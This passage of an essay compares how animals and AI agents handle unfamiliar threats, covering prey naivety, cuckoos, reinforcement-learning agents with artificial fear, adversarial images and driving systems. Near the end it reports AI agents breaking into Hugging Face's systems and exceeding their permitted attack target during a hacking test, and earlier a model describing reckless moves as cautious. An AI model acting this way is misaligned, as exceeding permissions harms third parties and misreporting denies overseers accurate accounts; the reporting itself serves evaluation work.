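Toads are a threat only when a predator attacks them, but most research on prey naivety concerns new threats that hunt. In 2007, Peter Banks and Chris Dickman distinguished three levels of naivety. At the first and most basic level, the prey does not recognise the predator as dangerous, like island bandicoots near dogs. At the second, it recognises the danger but responds in a way that doesn't work. British water voles, for instance, can escape many predators by diving into their burrows, but a female American mink is slim enough to follow. At the third, the response is suitable but too weak, as when an animal runs for cover but the new predator is faster than any it knows. Banks and Alexandra Carthey later added overreaction, in which the prey wastes time and energy on too strong a defence.

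An engineer would need to fix each of these failures differently. A more fearful vole would dive into its burrow sooner, but the mink would still follow it in.

Andrea Anton and colleagues (2020) combined studies from around the world and found that, on average, prey in seas and fresh water were naive towards introduced predators, but prey on land were not. So the bandicoots are not typical of the land animals studied, though the studies can't include prey that died out before anyone tested them. Naivety was strongest when the prey's community had no native predator of the same genus as the introduced one, which supports the idea that old defences extend to similar threats.

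Naivety also declined with time, disappearing after about 200 generations on average. That is two centuries for an animal with a new generation every year, and an introduced predator can destroy a population much sooner.

Prey can also lose defences when predators are absent. Charles Darwin noticed that animals on remote islands let people come very close. William Cooper and colleagues (2014) tested this in 66 species of lizard by comparing how close a person could get before the lizard fled. Island lizards let people come closer than mainland lizards did, and people could get closer on islands farther from the mainland. Body size and the speed of approach also mattered but did not explain the pattern.

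Animals can quickly lose an inherited fear that isn't useful. In 2003, conservationists moved northern quolls to islands without toads. Science News Explores' *Uh oh! New approach to saving this species imperiled it* reports that on one of these islands, which also lacked the quolls' main predators, the quolls lost their fear of predators within 13 generations. Chris Jolly and colleagues compared how quolls responded to the smell of dingoes and cats. Mainland quolls and their captive-born young avoided the smells, but island quolls did not, so the move that protected them from toads had left them vulnerable to older threats. They lost this fear in a small fraction of the 200 generations that prey take, on average, to overcome naivety.

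Some conservationists now put threatened animals in contact with predators before releasing them. In a study published in 2019, Alexandra Ross and colleagues let greater bilbies, rabbit-sized marsupials, live with a small number of feral cats in a large fenced reserve for two years. These bilbies became warier than bilbies in a section without cats. When the researchers moved animals from both groups to an area with cats, more of the cat-exposed bilbies survived the first weeks. Burrowing bettongs, another small marsupial, also became harder to approach after living with cats.

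Exposing bilbies to live cats is more realistic than showing captive animals a stuffed predator, because the cats really hunt. But some bilbies may learn from the cats while the least wary are eaten, and both effects make the average survivor more cautious. The difference between the two hardly matters to a conservationist, as long as enough animals survive, but it matters more to anyone who wants to build the same mechanism into a single machine.

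### Evolutionary traps

A toad that looks like a frog is an evolutionary trap, in which a cue that once guided animals well now leads them to a harmful choice. Martin Schlaepfer and colleagues introduced the term in 2002. These traps often involve no predator.

Mayflies are a well-studied case. An adult mayfly lives for about a day or less, and the female has to find water for her eggs. Light reflected from water is horizontally polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly from side to side. For most of the insects' history, little else on land reflected light in this way, so flying towards it was a reliable way to find water. György Kriska and colleagues showed in 1998 that mayflies also swarm over dry asphalt roads and lay their eggs there, where the eggs dry out. Dark asphalt can polarise light even more strongly than water does, so mayflies may prefer the road to the stream beside it.

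A mayfly can't learn its way out of this trap, because it dies before its eggs fail. Mayflies could evolve a way out, but only if some females are less attracted to asphalt, pass this on to their offspring, and still find water. In a 2013 review, Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih discuss what determines whether a population escapes a trap. A population is more likely to escape if animals survive their mistakes and can learn from them, if individuals already differ in how they respond, and if enough of them live through the early losses. A trap is harder to escape when the bad option is more attractive than the good ones.

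Quolls meet some of these conditions. They can learn from a small toad, and some avoid toads without training, but a large toad kills a quoll before it can learn.

People can also weaken a trap by changing the cue. Solar panels attract mayflies and other water insects for the same reason asphalt does. In 2010, Gábor Horváth and colleagues found that panels divided by white lines, which polarise light only weakly, attracted no more than a tenth as many of these insects as undivided panels.

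### Cuckoos and hosts that adapt to each other

Unlike the asphalt that threatens mayflies, a brood parasite changes when its hosts learn or evolve. The common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of another species, and when the cuckoo chick hatches, it pushes the host's eggs or chicks out. Many hosts have evolved to reject strange eggs, and cuckoos have evolved eggs that look like the host's. Different lines of female cuckoos specialise in different hosts and lay eggs that match.

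In the 1980s, Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke put model eggs into the nests of many British birds. Species that cuckoos could exploit often rejected eggs unlike their own, but species that make unsuitable hosts, because they nest in small holes or feed their chicks on seeds, seldom did. This suggests that egg rejection is a response to cuckoos rather than a general suspicion of odd things in the nest.

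Rejection can go wrong, because a host may throw out its own egg. Suppose a reed warbler normally has four eggs, and a cuckoo removes one of them when it lays its own. If the warbler does nothing, it raises four young from a normal nest and none from a parasitised one. If it tries to reject the odd egg, it loses one of its own in a normal nest. In a parasitised nest, it picks the cuckoo's egg 70% of the time and saves its remaining three. With p as the chance that the nest is parasitised, rejecting pays when

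p × 0.7 × 3 > (1 − p) × 1,

which means that p has to be above 32%. Now suppose the cuckoo's egg becomes a better match, so that the warbler picks the right egg only 30% of the time. The threshold rises to 53%. The cuckoo has made caution less worthwhile without becoming any less dangerous.

In 1996, Davies, Brooke and Alex Kacelnik calculated that reed warblers benefit from rejecting a well-matched egg only when the rate of cuckoo parasitism exceeds a threshold of between 19% and 41%, well above the usual rate in Britain. Reed warblers should therefore usually accept such an egg unless they have other evidence of a cuckoo. They do reject more eggs after seeing a stuffed cuckoo at the nest.

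Neither the host nor the parasite reaches a final solution. In 2012, Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens reported that the eggs of the tawny-flanked prinia, an African warbler, and of the cuckoo finch, which lays its eggs in prinia nests, had both changed noticeably over about 40 years. A prinia that could recognise cuckoo finch eggs from earlier generations might miss the current ones.

Hosts can also defend themselves by attacking the adult parasite. In 2025, William Feeney, James Kennerley and colleagues described a whining alarm call that more than 20 bird species on several continents give when they see a brood parasite. Some of these species have evolved separately for about 50 million years, yet their calls sound alike. Birds that heard recordings of the call came to investigate, apparently without having to learn what it meant. But they seem to learn when to make it. Earlier, Feeney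 and Naomi Langmore had found that superb fairy-wrens with no experience of cuckoos ignored them until they saw other fairy-wrens mobbing one.

The birds are therefore born with a general response, which is to come and look when they hear this sound, and they learn which animals are enemies. This defence could quickly extend to a new parasite, provided that some bird identifies it first, but it also requires neighbours. Quolls mostly live alone, so they have few chances to learn about toads from each other, according to *The flexibility of social learning and its conservation implications in mammals*.

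### Whether invasive species prove robustness

Lehman and colleagues cite invasive species as evidence that evolution produces animals that can cope with the unknown. The cane toad is a striking example. But people notice introduced species that spread far more often than those that die out soon after release.

In 1996, Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed the "tens rule", a rough guide in which about one in ten imported species appears in the wild, one in ten of those establishes a lasting population, and one in ten of those becomes a pest. They allowed each proportion to vary between about 5% and 20%.

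Later work found much higher rates for some groups. In 2005, Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer reported that about half of the vertebrate species introduced between Europe and North America established themselves, and about half of those spread widely. In a 2018 review, Jeschke and Petr Pyšek concluded that the evidence does not support the tens rule, and suggested rates of about 50% for vertebrates and 25% for other organisms at each step.

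This is better for the robustness claim than the tens rule, but half of the introductions still fail, and the true failure rate may be higher because failures are easier to miss. The successes are also a biased sample of animals facing the unknown, because people often choose hardy species, take them to places with a familiar climate and release them repeatedly. The number of animals released is one of the most consistent predictors of success, and it has nothing to do with how an individual handles danger. Invaders also tend to leave many of their parasites behind.

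Some evidence suggests that flexible behaviour helps. In 2005, Daniel Sol and colleagues examined more than 600 introductions of birds and found that species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. This supports learning as a cause of success, but not particularly fear. In the same year, Lynn Martin and Lisa Fitzgerald found that house sparrows from a recently founded population in Panama were more willing to eat unfamiliar foods than sparrows from a long-established one in New Jersey. An animal arriving somewhere new may need to try strange foods more than it needs to avoid them, but a bold predator arriving where toxic toads live would probably die.

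The toad's success also harms many other species. In 2018, researchers looked for resistance in the relevant stretch of the genome in 77 species from Madagascar, where a different toxic toad had recently arrived. Only one, a rodent, showed possible resistance, as reported in The Scientist's *Image of the Day*. If we count invaders as evidence for robustness, we also have to count the predators they poison as evidence against it.

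### Genetic diversity and disease

Variety within a population matters most against parasites and pathogens, which reproduce quickly and so can adapt to whatever type of host is most common. When hosts differ, a strain that infects one well may be poor at infecting its neighbour. Farmers have long known that a disease can spread quickly through a field of identical plants.

Alice Ekroth, Charlotte Rafaluk-Mohr and Kayla King (2019) looked for the same effect outside agriculture. They combined 67 results from 23 studies in a meta-analysis and found that parasites generally did worse in genetically diverse host populations. The effect depended on the kind of parasite, and the evidence was clearer for microscopic parasites than for larger ones such as worms. The size of the effect also differed between laboratory and field studies.

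Genetic diversity protects the population as a whole from disease. An animal in a diverse population may be no more resistant than one in a uniform population, but its neighbours are less likely to pass on a strain suited to it. Individual caution cannot replace this protection. The same concern applies when many users depend on identical copies of an AI model.

A population that survives one threat can lose genetic diversity it needs to adapt to the next. *Population genomics of a predatory mammal reveals patterns of decline* compared the genomes of 352 northern quolls from across Australia. Population declines had severely reduced their genetic diversity, and toads had made the loss worse. Quolls on toad-free islands had kept most of their founders' diversity after 16 years. Mainland survivors may be better at avoiding toads, but they have less genetic variation for adapting to another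 new threat.

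## Animals, people and machines compared in unfamiliar situations

Animals such as quolls and lizards can fail badly against a new threat. To find out whether a machine would do better, researchers have to give animals and machines the same problem. A team at Northwestern University has done this with mice, simulated agents and a robot that chases them.

### Mice and agents in the same arena

In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) compared eight mice with agents trained by reinforcement learning. The mice had to cross a hexagonal arena about 2.3 metres wide, full of obstacles, to reach water on the far side. A robot drove towards the mouse whenever it had a clear view, and otherwise searched hidden spots at random. If the robot came within 27.5 cm of the mouse, this counted as a capture and the mouse got a blast of air.

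The agents crossed a simulation of the same arena and could see the robot only when no obstacle blocked the view. They received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for a capture. The main agent used TDMPC-2, a method that learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan a few steps ahead.

The mice reached the goal without being captured in 86% of runs, and the agent in about 80%. But the agent headed straight for the goal and never followed the walls, while the mice often waited near the entrance and followed the walls on about 70% of their paths. Two other common kinds of agent became just as reckless after enough training.

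Han and colleagues also write that mice avoided the robot after a single blast, whereas agents typically needed several, but they give no numbers for this comparison. The study followed a procedure that Lai, Espinosa and colleagues describe in *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity*, in which mice spent several days learning the arena before they met the robot. This gave the mice a head start over the agent, which began with random connections.

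The mice were not born afraid of the robot. When Lai and colleagues switched off its air blast in a pilot test with two mice, the mice sometimes climbed onto the robot and rode it. They typically stayed 25 cm away with the blast off and 93 cm away with it on. Like island bandicoots near dogs, the mice did not at first recognise the robot as a threat, but they could learn that it was one because the first attack was harmless.

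Some behaviour that looks cautious may have other causes. In the arena with obstacles, mice took more varied routes when the robot was present, then went back to running along the walls when Lai and colleagues took it away. Following walls may therefore be partly a habit of mice that feel fairly safe. Pausing near the entrance is better evidence of caution, since mice did it 2.8 times per run with the robot and 1.2 times without it.

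All eight mice also seemed to bait the robot. A mouse would show itself, retreat towards the entrance until the robot came close, and then dash around it to the water. Lai and colleagues caution that the mouse might have frozen and then escaped, without any plan. The dash worked because the robot moved at only about a third of a mouse's speed, and many real predators are much faster.

### Two changes to the agent

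Han and colleagues made two changes to TDMPC-2 to make it behave more like a mouse. Like many agents, TDMPC-2 stores its experiences and trains repeatedly on samples of them. The first change made dangerous experiences count for more in training. In short tests, the agent learned best when dangerous experiences made up half of each training sample. In the longer experiments, the researchers relied mainly on multiplying the penalty in these experiences by 200. The agent then took more varied routes and followed walls more, but it still rarely waited at the entrance.

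An existing method that penalises surprise did not make it wait either, so they added a penalty of their own. It changed the target towards which the agent moves its estimate of an action's value:

target = r + γ[Q(s′, π(s′)) − α Varₐ Q(s′, a)].

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor. Q(s′, π(s′)) is the estimated value of the action that the agent's policy would choose in that state. The last term, which is new, is the variance of the estimated values of all the actions available there, Varₐ Q(s′, a), weighted by α. The researchers estimated the variance from 400 sample actions and five separate networks, and used an α of 0.1 or 0.2.

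Suppose an agent can move to a sheltered spot or an exposed one. In the sheltered spot, half of the possible actions are worth 0.8 and the other half 0.7. In the exposed spot, half are worth 0.9, but the other half lead to the robot and are worth −0.9. An ordinary agent prefers the exposed spot because its best action is worth more. But the variance is 0.81 in the exposed spot and only 0.0025 in the sheltered one. If the agent subtracts α times the variance from the value of the best action, with α at 0.2, the exposed spot falls to about 0.74 while the sheltered spot stays at almost 0.8, so the agent chooses the sheltered spot.

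The two changes together had a large effect:

| Measure | Mice | Standard agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal without capture | 86% | About 80% | Not reported |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |
| Runs that began with a wait | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average length of a run, in steps of a quarter of a second | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |

The variance penalty depends on how much the choice of action matters, not on how dangerous a place is. If every action in a state were worth −0.9, the variance would be zero and there would be no penalty. The same could happen with a new kind of predator, because an agent that didn't recognise it might assign the same value to every action. The five networks may help by disagreeing about unfamiliar situations, which would raise the variance, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

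### Resembling a mouse and surviving

The table's most important omission is the modified agent's success rate. Without it, readers can't tell whether the agent became safer or only slower. The average run lengths don't settle this because they exclude runs of more than 50 steps, which may include any where the agent hardly left the entrance.

The overlap figure is also less impressive than it looks. It measures only whether mice and agents visited the same places, not how often or in what way. The standard agent visited 21% of the arena and the mice 77%. If overlap means the places both visited as a share of the places either visited, the standard agent could not have scored above 28%, and an agent that visited the whole arena would have scored 77% without being cautious at all. The researchers also combined paths from two modified agents with different values of α for the comparison with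 mice, which would tend to increase the area covered.

Han and colleagues set a reward for success and a penalty for capture of equal size because a drink of water and a blast of air are both fairly mild. This is reasonable for the experiment, but it gave the agent no reason to treat capture as death. An agent that can stay at the entrance for a reward of 0 should cross whenever its chance of success is above 50%. If the penalty were 200 times the reward, it should cross only when its chance is above 99.5%. Raising the penalty therefore resembles lowering the alarm threshold in Nesse's smoke detector principle, and an engineer could raise it without studying mice.

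Even with equal values, waiting should have been worthwhile if it made the agent much safer. With the study's discount factor of 0.995, seven extra steps reduce the value of the reward by only about 3%. By a rough calculation, waiting would be worthwhile if it raised the agent's success rate from 80% to just over 81%. Either the agent failed to learn this improvement during training, or waiting did little to prevent captures in the simulation.

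When the researchers trained agents with this kind of network on recorded mouse paths, one method reproduced the waiting and two others did not. Since such a network can learn to wait, the standard agent's recklessness probably came from its rewards and training rather than from a limit on what the network can represent.

The study shows that two fairly simple changes can make an agent hesitate in the arena where it trained. The robot and its way of hunting stayed the same, so the study didn't test whether the agent would cope with a new threat. A direct test would release a faster robot, or one that lies in wait, and count how often each agent got caught. Han and colleagues describe the modified agent as a proof of concept whose training was unstable, and no other group seems to have published a replication.

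They also gave the task to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. It headed for the goal as recklessly as the standard agent, although it described its moves as cautious. They ran only a few trials because of the expense. They asked the model for one move at a time and didn't mention waiting, and their sample answer described moving towards the goal. These results are weak evidence about language models in general, and even weaker evidence about those of late 2026.

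### A planner that survived without fear

An earlier agent matched mice at avoiding a robot in the same kind of arena, without anything resembling fear. In *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning*, Espinosa, Wink and colleagues (2022) recorded 230 runs by two mice, which avoided the robot in 86% of them. The researchers then had a computer-controlled prey face the real robot.

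The agent planned by imagining possible routes, but the number of routes grows too quickly with distance for it to examine them all. It had about 150 milliseconds for each decision, the time a mouse takes to cross one cell of the arena. In simulation, a standard planning method had to sample 175,000 branches per decision to survive as often as mice, while the new method needed about 100.

To reduce the effort of planning, Espinosa and colleagues had the agent consider only routes between places where an enclosed area meets an open one, such as the edge of an obstacle. They chose these places because a prey animal can hide there or look out from them. In 100 runs against the real robot, the agent's survival rate was comparable to that of the mice.

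This agent had a built-in assumption about space, much as an animal might have an evolved prior. The assumption should carry over to any predator that hunts by sight, but it would help less against one that follows a scent around the obstacles. The agent also started with a map of the arena and a model of how the robot behaved, so the threat wasn't new to it. Its success shows that fear isn't necessary when the agent already understands the threat.

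Animal-like behaviour can also emerge from ordinary training in a richer world. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes ForageWorld, a large simulated landscape where agents search for scattered food that runs out while predators threaten them. According to the Kempner Institute's summary of the paper, agents learned to explore systematically, remember food patches and plan ahead, as foraging insects and rodents do, without special mechanisms for these behaviours. So before engineers add an instinct to an agent, they might check whether a more demanding training world produces the same behaviour.

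### Images designed to fool brains and networks

The robot in the arena always hunted in the same way. A tougher opponent would study its target and look for an input that makes it fail. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found such inputs for networks that recognise images. They changed pictures too slightly for people to notice, yet the networks misidentified them. Because people seemed immune to these adversarial images, many researchers took them as evidence that evolved vision is far more robust than machine vision.

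Images altered to fool neural networks can also mislead people, at least when they see them only briefly. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues designed images to fool ten networks at once and flashed them to volunteers for less than a tenth of a second. The volunteers had to choose between two answers, such as snake or spider, and the alterations made them more likely to choose the wrong one. As a control, the researchers turned the same alterations upside down before adding them to the pictures, and these caused fewer mistakes. People often mistook one altered spider for a snake in a brief flash, but those who had longer to look usually got it right.

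In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues made much smaller changes and let people look for as long as they liked. No pixel changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. People saw two altered versions of the same picture, for example of a vase, and had to say which looked more like a cat. They were slightly more likely than chance to choose the version that the researchers had altered to make networks classify it as a cat. But this small shift in a forced choice is far milder than the effect on an unprotected network, which may classify the vase as a cat with high confidence.

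The comparison isn't quite fair to networks, because an attacker can copy a network and calculate exactly how each pixel affects its answer, which nobody can do with a human brain. Chong Guo and colleagues came closer in 2022 by recording from neurons in a part of the monkey brain that helps recognise objects, and designing small changes to images that would alter the neurons' activity as much as possible. The neurons were about as easy to disturb as the units of networks trained to resist such attacks.

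Monkeys may still recognise objects more reliably than the responses of their individual neurons suggest, because they can combine signals from many neurons, look again or move their heads. If so, copying the responses of single neurons wouldn't make a network robust, and engineers would also have to copy how the brain uses those responses.

Attacks on human vision have also improved as networks have become more like it. In 2023, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo used attack-resistant networks to design fairly small changes to images that strongly altered what people saw. Human vision had therefore seemed immune partly because earlier attacks were weak.

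Defences borrowed from biology can also fail against attacks designed to beat them. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence, inspired partly by eye movements, in which a network looks at several versions of an image at different resolutions. It held up well against standard attacks, but within months Jie Zhang and colleagues designed an attack specifically for it and removed most of its robustness. Cuckoos also overcome warblers' defences by evolving eggs that look more like the warblers' own, but this takes many generations.

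### Unfamiliar games

Adversarial images test how a system copes with small changes to familiar things, while ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether it can work out something new. Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that players receive no instructions and have to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan their actions. People can solve all of the games.

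When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.50%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it did not succeed by trying thousands of moves. ARC Prize observed that it wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation it invented.

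Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember between moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse previous work. The first score is better for comparing models from different companies because they all play under the same conditions.

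Memory seems to have mattered more than how long the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points higher than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum effort. A player that keeps forgetting why it made its last move will look bad at handling novelty even if it reasons well.

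But the harness can't explain all of the progress. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes similar changes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, and tripling that gives only about 23%. Astra did much better than Sol under either condition.

These results are evidence that machines can learn unfamiliar tasks from little experience. But a model may have practised on similar games, because ARC Prize keeps the scored games private but has published others of the same type.

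The games are also safe, because a player who loses can start again. The right response is always to keep playing, so the games don't test whether a player would leave something unfamiliar alone, as a forager does with a strange mushroom. An agent that quickly masters new games might even be more dangerous if it explored a power station the same way.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation based on this incident, which checks whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Another model, Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how a model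 would behave in situations its developers had not imagined.

### Driving in another country

Lehman and colleagues used driving to illustrate the gap between people and machines. In January 2025, they wrote that it seemed "exceedingly ambitious" to train a self-driving system only in the United States and use it in Britain without further training. People regularly switch between driving in the two countries, though they find it uncomfortable.

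People also make mistakes when crossing unfamiliar roads. In 1931, Winston Churchill looked the wrong way while crossing Fifth Avenue in New York, and a car hit him. London paints "look right" on the road at many crossings for visitors. Checking one side first is a learned habit that works well at home but becomes dangerous where traffic drives on the other side, much as an inherited instinct can become an evolutionary trap when an animal's environment changes.

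Wayve, a London company, has taken its driving system in the opposite direction, from Britain to the United States. In 2025, it reported that the system, developed mainly on British roads, drove about as well in the United States as in Britain after training on 500 hours of American data collected over eight weeks. These are the company's own figures, from tests with a person ready to take over. Wayve has since reported driving in many other cities in Europe, Japan and North America without first collecting data in each one.

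Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has been more cautious. When it took its cars to Tokyo in 2025, drivers from a local taxi company first drove them manually to map the streets. Later that year, Waymo announced plans for London, again starting with people behind the wheel. A company has good reasons to prepare this way even if its system would probably manage without it, so the preparation doesn't show that Waymo's system would otherwise have failed.

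Lehman and colleagues were right that a system could need local training, but on Wayve's figures it needed surprisingly little. Five hundred hours is about 80 minutes of driving a day for a year. A tourist who rents a car at the airport has had none of that practice, but has spent years among roads, signs and other people, and knows before setting off that the traffic will be on the other side.

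## Trials of fear, surprise and caution built into artificial agents

Engineers have built artificial versions of fear, surprise and caution, usually as an intrinsic reward or penalty like the one that made a simulated agent wait at the entrance as mice do. These are meant to help in situations nobody has prepared the agent for. Five hundred hours of local data can prepare a driving system for another country, for example, but only if its developers know it is going there. In most systems with artificial fear, surprise or caution, the designers still decide what counts as dangerous.

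### A penalty for getting close to disaster

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) tries to fix a fault in deep Q-learning. Once an agent learns to avoid a disaster, its stored experience gradually fills with safe moments. When the last examples of the disaster have dropped out, training no longer teaches the agent to avoid it, and the agent may make the same mistake again. A larger penalty for the disaster doesn't help, because the agent forgets the penalty too.

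Their agent has a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F(s) that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps (the "fear radius"). After every catastrophe, the agent puts the last few states before it into a separate store of danger states, and the earlier ones into a store of safe states. The fear model trains on equal numbers of each, so it keeps seeing disasters however rare they become. The agent then moves its estimate of an action's value towards

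target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action there, and λ sets the strength of the fear. Suppose a step towards a cliff edge has a value of 10 and a 20% chance of leading to a fall, while a step back has a value of 4 and no risk. With λ at 40, the value of the step towards the edge falls to 2, so the agent steps back.

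Lipton and colleagues used a λ of 40 in a toy problem where a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill, but dies if it goes over the top. An ordinary agent soon learned to stop short of the edge, but with further training it went back to walking uphill wherever it stood. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Simply training more often on catastrophes did not help.

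The warning also has to come early enough. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, a fear radius of 5 steps sometimes failed because the pole was already certain to fall by then, so the researchers increased it to 20.

In three Atari games, the researchers treated every lost life as a catastrophe. The fearful agents scored higher than ordinary ones in all three games, but in *Seaquest* they lost lives at about the same rate as the ordinary agents.

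The paper also proves a limit on how much fear can reduce reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. With ε at 1%, the limit is 0.005 for the λ of 0.5 used in the Atari games, but 0.4 for the λ of 40 used on the hill, which is a weak guarantee.

Intrinsic fear helps an agent remember a danger it has already met. Somebody has to tell the agent which states count as catastrophes, and the agent has to experience several of them before the fear model is useful.

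### Learning fear from examples

An animal can't learn from its own death. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) therefore gave an agent examples of danger in advance, much as a parent warns a child about a hot stove. The agent had to follow a pavement to a goal in a simulated world, seeing only part of its surroundings. Walking into the road ended the episode without a penalty, so the agent had no direct sign that dying was bad.

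The researchers recorded 38 short sequences of approaching the road and 38 of moving in other directions. A memory network compared the agent's last three views with these recordings and penalised the agent when the match with danger exceeded a threshold. An earlier version of the method compared only single images.

| Agent | Average episode length (maximum 150 steps) | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
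| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, low threshold (0.25) | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, middle threshold (0.60) | 135 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, high threshold (0.95) | 108 | 0.001 |

With a low threshold, anything vaguely like walking into the road triggers the penalty. Sanchez and colleagues compare the resulting avoidance to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people may come to fear irrelevant features of a situation. The comparison fits only loosely, because the longest episodes occurred at the middle threshold.

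None of these agents was very useful. A method that started from a known good policy received an average reward of 0.77, and an agent that only turned in place should have survived all 150 steps.

The agent that feared single images did worst. Its fear penalties averaged about 0.5 per step, which gave it an incentive to walk into the road, since dying ended the penalties. Natural selection removes animals that escape fear by dying, but an engineer has to prevent this deliberately, for example by penalizing death more than any amount of fear.

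### Fear in driving systems

In 2023, Xiangkun He and colleagues described a driving agent inspired by the amygdala. It learns to predict danger and tries to earn reward while keeping its predicted fear below a limit. They reported that it committed fewer safety violations than other agents and performed about as well as 30 certified human drivers in simulated emergencies. According to *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent trains against an adversary that tries to make it as fearful as possible. This should produce harder situations than ordinary traffic does, but only ones the simulator can represent.

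Rong and colleagues built a driving system, also called Brain-SAD, that uses fear to choose between two policies. A group of neural networks imagines the next few moments of traffic, and the system calculates fear from

F = βc + (1 − β)σ,

where c is the predicted risk of a collision, σ is the uncertainty of the predictions, and β sets the balance between them. When fear is low, the system uses a policy that plans for the long run. When fear is high, an emergency policy takes over and considers how hard the car has to brake. If the car is closing on another at speed v and has a distance d in which to stop, it needs a deceleration of v²/2d. At 10 metres per second, that is 2 m/s² with 25 metres to spare and 5 m/s² with 10.

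In simulations of a busy junction, Brain-SAD got through without a collision in 97.1% of episodes, compared with 93.5% for He's agent and 96.7% for the best of the 13 other methods. Each figure covers three rounds of 150 episodes, so Brain-SAD's lead over the next-best method was two episodes. The systems trained in these same episodes, so the figures don't measure how well they would drive somewhere new.

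Tests with parts of the system removed suggest that fear helped in ordinary driving but mattered less in emergencies. At a simpler junction, the long-run policy alone succeeded in 97.3% of episodes, compared with 93.6% without its fear penalty. Removing the braking demand lowered the emergency policy's success rate from 93.3% to 92.0%. Also removing a fixed limit on steering and acceleration, which is unrelated to fear, lowered it to 82.0%.

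The threats were also predictable. At the simpler junction, a car turned suddenly across the road at the 39th second of every episode. Brain-SAD finished in 22 seconds on average, so it had usually left before the car appeared, unless the two times are measured from different starting points.

Surprisingly, the fearful system also left less room for error than some others. At the busy junction, its median time to collision (the time until it would hit a neighbouring car if neither changed speed) was 1.1 seconds, compared with 1.6 for the most cautious method. Rong and colleagues attribute the smaller margin to confidence gained through experience. But a small margin is safe only while other drivers behave as they did in training.

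### Calling for an expert

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for fear in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*. Their system, SAGE, hands control to an expert when fear passes a threshold, then learns from what the expert does. The threshold depends on curiosity, their term for how badly the system predicted what just happened. Curiosity makes SAGE more cautious, although it normally draws agents towards new things.

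Suppose fear is 0.4. On a familiar road, the threshold might be 0.7, so the system keeps driving. If its recent predictions have been poor, this surprise makes it more cautious: the threshold might drop to 0.35, and the expert takes over even though the predicted danger hasn't changed.

Hu and colleagues tested SAGE on real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, including versions in which they made other cars behave more dangerously. The table gives results on 100 scenes that the agents had not trained on.

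| Agent | Success, ordinary traffic | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Success, hostile traffic | Collisions, hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 71.0% | 21.2% | 46.8% | 43.8% |
| He's fear-inspired agent | 83.8% | 12.4% | 63.8% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6% | 13.2% |

SAGE's advantage was largest in hostile traffic, but SAGE had also learned from an expert, so fear may not explain all of that advantage. Tests on a small wheeled robot help separate the two effects, because they included an agent that learned from an expert without the fear signal. In 80 runs past fixed and moving obstacles, standard reinforcement learning succeeded 47 times, the expert-taught agent 70 times and SAGE 80 times. Expert teaching alone could therefore account for most of the improvement. Eighty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly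 4%, which might be acceptable for a robot moving at walking pace or slower but not for a car.

The expert had always prepared for the threat, which was new only to the agent. When the researchers moved the agent to an unfamiliar route, they supplied an expert that had trained on that route. When a pedestrian stepped out from in front of a parked truck, the expert had learned from human demonstrations and corrections. Similarly, a young monkey can learn to fear snakes from a companion that already fears them. Handing over control may not help if nobody knows what to do.

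Both systems also measure uncertainty in a way that ignores disagreement between their networks. Each network estimates the spread of its own predictions, and σ is the average of these estimates. Suppose one network predicts that a car will be 10 metres away and another predicts 30, each with an estimated spread of 1 metre. Then σ is 1 metre, even though the predictions differ by 20. Such a difference is often the best clue that a situation is unfamiliar. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fear may be badly calibrated in highly unusual situations, where it matters most.

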